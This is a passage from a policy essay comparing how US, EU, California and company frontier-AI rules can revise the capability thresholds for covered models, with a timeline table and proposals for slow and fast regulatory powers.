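By contrast, a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the models covered, but the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

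A joint resolution, like a new law, needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, so the Secretary's proposal would have no legal force by itself. It could still be useful, because it would give Congress a text written by people who had tested the models, and the Secretary could propose either a lower or a higher figure. In the test case, the Secretary, the House, the Senate and the president would all have to act. They could finish in days if they all agreed, but the bill as Biometric Update describes it sets no deadline for any of them.

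The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This deadline pushes legislators to review the whole scheme, including the threshold, but if they are too busy or divided to act, the most dangerous models would lose their oversight along with the harmless ones.

Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Congress had not yet passed their bill or any other frontier AI law, which suggests that a change needing congressional approval might take a long time.

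### The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals

Two proposals from late 2026 would give officials much more power over individual models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

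In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes". It matters a great deal whether the definition of a covered model can adapt too, because even evaluators who can demand safer behaviour from every model in the tier can't examine one outside it. The same goes for MONITOR, since its licence requirement applies only to the models listed as needing a licence.

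Hashim and colleagues find that the SAFE AI Act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress had passed the bill on the day of the laboratory's finding, its regular testing would begin in August 2028. An emergency order could deal with the chatbot much sooner, if the final text allows such orders against models below the threshold.

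### When companies revise their own thresholds

Companies can change their capability thresholds faster than any government can change its own, because nobody else has to agree. They can also change what happens when a model crosses a threshold, which may matter more.

Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023, sometimes to make it stricter. In March 2025, for example, it added another threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it left the weapons threshold unchanged but narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, so that security measures no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. About a week later it applied that standard to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute to meet its own requirement.

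The February 2026 revision went further by dropping Anthropic's unilateral commitment to hold back a model or pause its training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic argued that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that one company couldn't put some of the strongest safeguards in place without help from governments, which had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors went ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, warned in the same article that without fixed triggers, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

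Anthropic is right that the tests are weak, and a rule that requires a clear yes or no will sometimes force a guess. Its argument about competitors is harder to accept as a reason to trust company policies. If one developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for everyone. A law that applied to all developers would remove that problem, and Anthropic's reasoning supports one.

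In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities in its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new version had also largely dropped a promise to test fine-tuned models, and that OpenAI hadn't listed this among the changes.

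California now requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would expose a silent change like the one Adler described, but the state can't reject a change for being poorly justified. The July FRONTIER text has a similar 30-day rule and adds minimum requirements for frameworks, which the official would review every year. A company could then revise its thresholds only within those limits.

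Many advocacy groups want governments to set the standards outright. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments. The organisations welcomed the companies' recent promises of transparency but pointed out that this transparency extends only as far as the companies allow.

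In the test case, a company with a good policy could apply stricter safeguards the same day, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 before it had proof they were necessary. The start-up has no such policy, and SB 53 doesn't require one from a developer of its size.

### Steps and shortest times

The times below are counted from when officials or legislators have the laboratory's results. They exclude delays from lawsuits and the time needed to draft a legal text. The two American bills are treated as though Congress had passed them.

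| Route | Steps to bring the chatbot in | Shortest time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | 3: the Commission checks the evidence, hears the provider and decides | About 4 weeks | The model may not match the most advanced ones |
| Lower EU threshold | 4: expert consultation, public comment, adoption, no objection from Parliament or Council | About 4 months | Brings in many other models |
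| California SB 53 | 4: a bill, a vote in each house, the governor's signature | 11 months normally, a few weeks with a two-thirds vote | The legislature has to act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 3: a vote in each house, the president's signature | No route without a new law | The official can only raise thresholds |
| 2025 Senate bill | 4: the Secretary's proposal, a vote in each house, the president's signature | Days in theory, with no deadline | Congress has to agree |
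| Company policy | 1: the company decides | Same day | The company may have no policy, or may reverse it |

Who has to act matters more than the number of steps. Revising California's threshold or the lower European one takes four steps, but California's legislature can leave its threshold unchanged by not voting, while the European Parliament and the Council have to object if they want to stop the Commission. A drafter can therefore choose what happens if the legislature does nothing. The law can let the experts' proposed threshold take effect unless the legislature rejects it, or keep the old figure until the legislature approves a new one.

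American law limits the first option. Since the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress generally can't overturn an agency's decision without passing a measure that goes to the president, and a president who supported the agency could veto it. Congress could instead keep the right of approval and commit to voting within, say, 30 days of the Secretary's proposal, with no amendments allowed. It has used similar fast-track rules for trade agreements. These rules would make it harder for a proposal to fail because Congress never voted on it, although Congress can change its own procedures at any time.

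### The worry about discretion

People who distrust a flexible threshold usually worry about the official who controls it. An official who can add any model to the tier can threaten a company that has annoyed the government. Developers also find it harder to plan, because a model below the published figure can still be added after release. Large companies with more lobbyists may persuade the official to add a smaller rival's model or remove their own.

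There are good reasons to keep some decisions with elected legislators. Someone who thinks a law goes too far can vote against the people who passed it, but has much less influence over an under secretary. Courts also look closely at broad delegations of power, so a vague clause may lead to years of litigation instead of a quick decision.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) emphasises the opposite danger. In its comments on the draft of the 2025 California report, it argued that every threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers should design definitions they can update quickly, regularly and easily. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, made a related point about the FRONTIER Act in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He thinks that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work, and would instead rely on competing private verifiers that the government holds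 to account.

Verifiers can keep the tests up to date but can't correct the threshold. Under the July bill, they would assess only developers in the top tier, so they would never assess the start-up.

Delay also does far more harm when it keeps a dangerous model out of the tier than when it keeps a harmless one in. A power that works quickly only when it lightens duties protects against the less harmful mistake. The July FRONTIER text allows duties to be lightened only slowly and doesn't allow them to be increased at all.

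Abuse is a much greater concern when an official can single out one company than when the official changes a threshold that applies to everyone. But a general threshold is slow to change and also covers harmless models. No single power is both quick to use and hard to misuse, so a good law would include both powers, each with its own limits.

### A slow power and a fast one

The slow power would let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold by regulation, after public comment. Each year, the agency would have to review whether the threshold is too low and whether it is too high, and publish its evidence on both questions. Companies below the threshold file few reports, so the agency would need to test a sample of their models to get that evidence. If the agency lowers the threshold, it should give companies time to prepare, but an increase could take effect at once.

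The fast power would let the agency regulate a single model below the threshold. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act already contains most of the protections this power needs, although the bill applies them to emergency orders against models above the threshold. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives a copy of every order.

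Placing a model in a tier is milder than ordering its developer to switch it off, so the agency could reasonably act on less evidence. Two sets of independent tests showing the same dangerous ability might be enough for a provisional order. The law should require more evidence to remove a model from a tier, since a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. The law should also name the grounds for an order, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, so that an official can't use the power against a chatbot because of its political opinions.

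Under these rules, the agency could spend a week repeating the laboratory's tests and issue a provisional order on day 8. The start-up would then have to protect the model's weights, report incidents and block the dangerous answers. The order would expire on day 53 unless the agency had made its case for a final one, which would last until day 143. If officials thought that many models of this size had the same ability, they could also begin lowering the general threshold on day 8. If that took 270 days, it would finish on day 278. The agency would have to renew the final order twice to keep it in force until then, and defend its evidence each time.

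If nobody acted, the order would lapse and the start-up would be free of the extra duties. That is the right default for a decision about one company, because the official has to act to keep the duties in place. For the general threshold, it is better to keep the existing figure by default and require the agency to publish an explanation if it misses its yearly review. A formula tied to the largest training run could adjust the figure automatically, but it would follow the size of the biggest models, not the abilities of small ones.

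An agency can't use any of these powers without enough staff. Commenting on a blueprint for federal testing before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that such a requirement is effective only as far as CAISI has the people and tools to keep up with new models. It suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Far more developers fall below the threshold than above it, and an agency that can barely keep up with five companies won't find the start-up's chatbot by itself. It will depend on outside laboratories to send it their results, so the law should require it to respond to them within a fixed time, as the FDA must respond to a petition.
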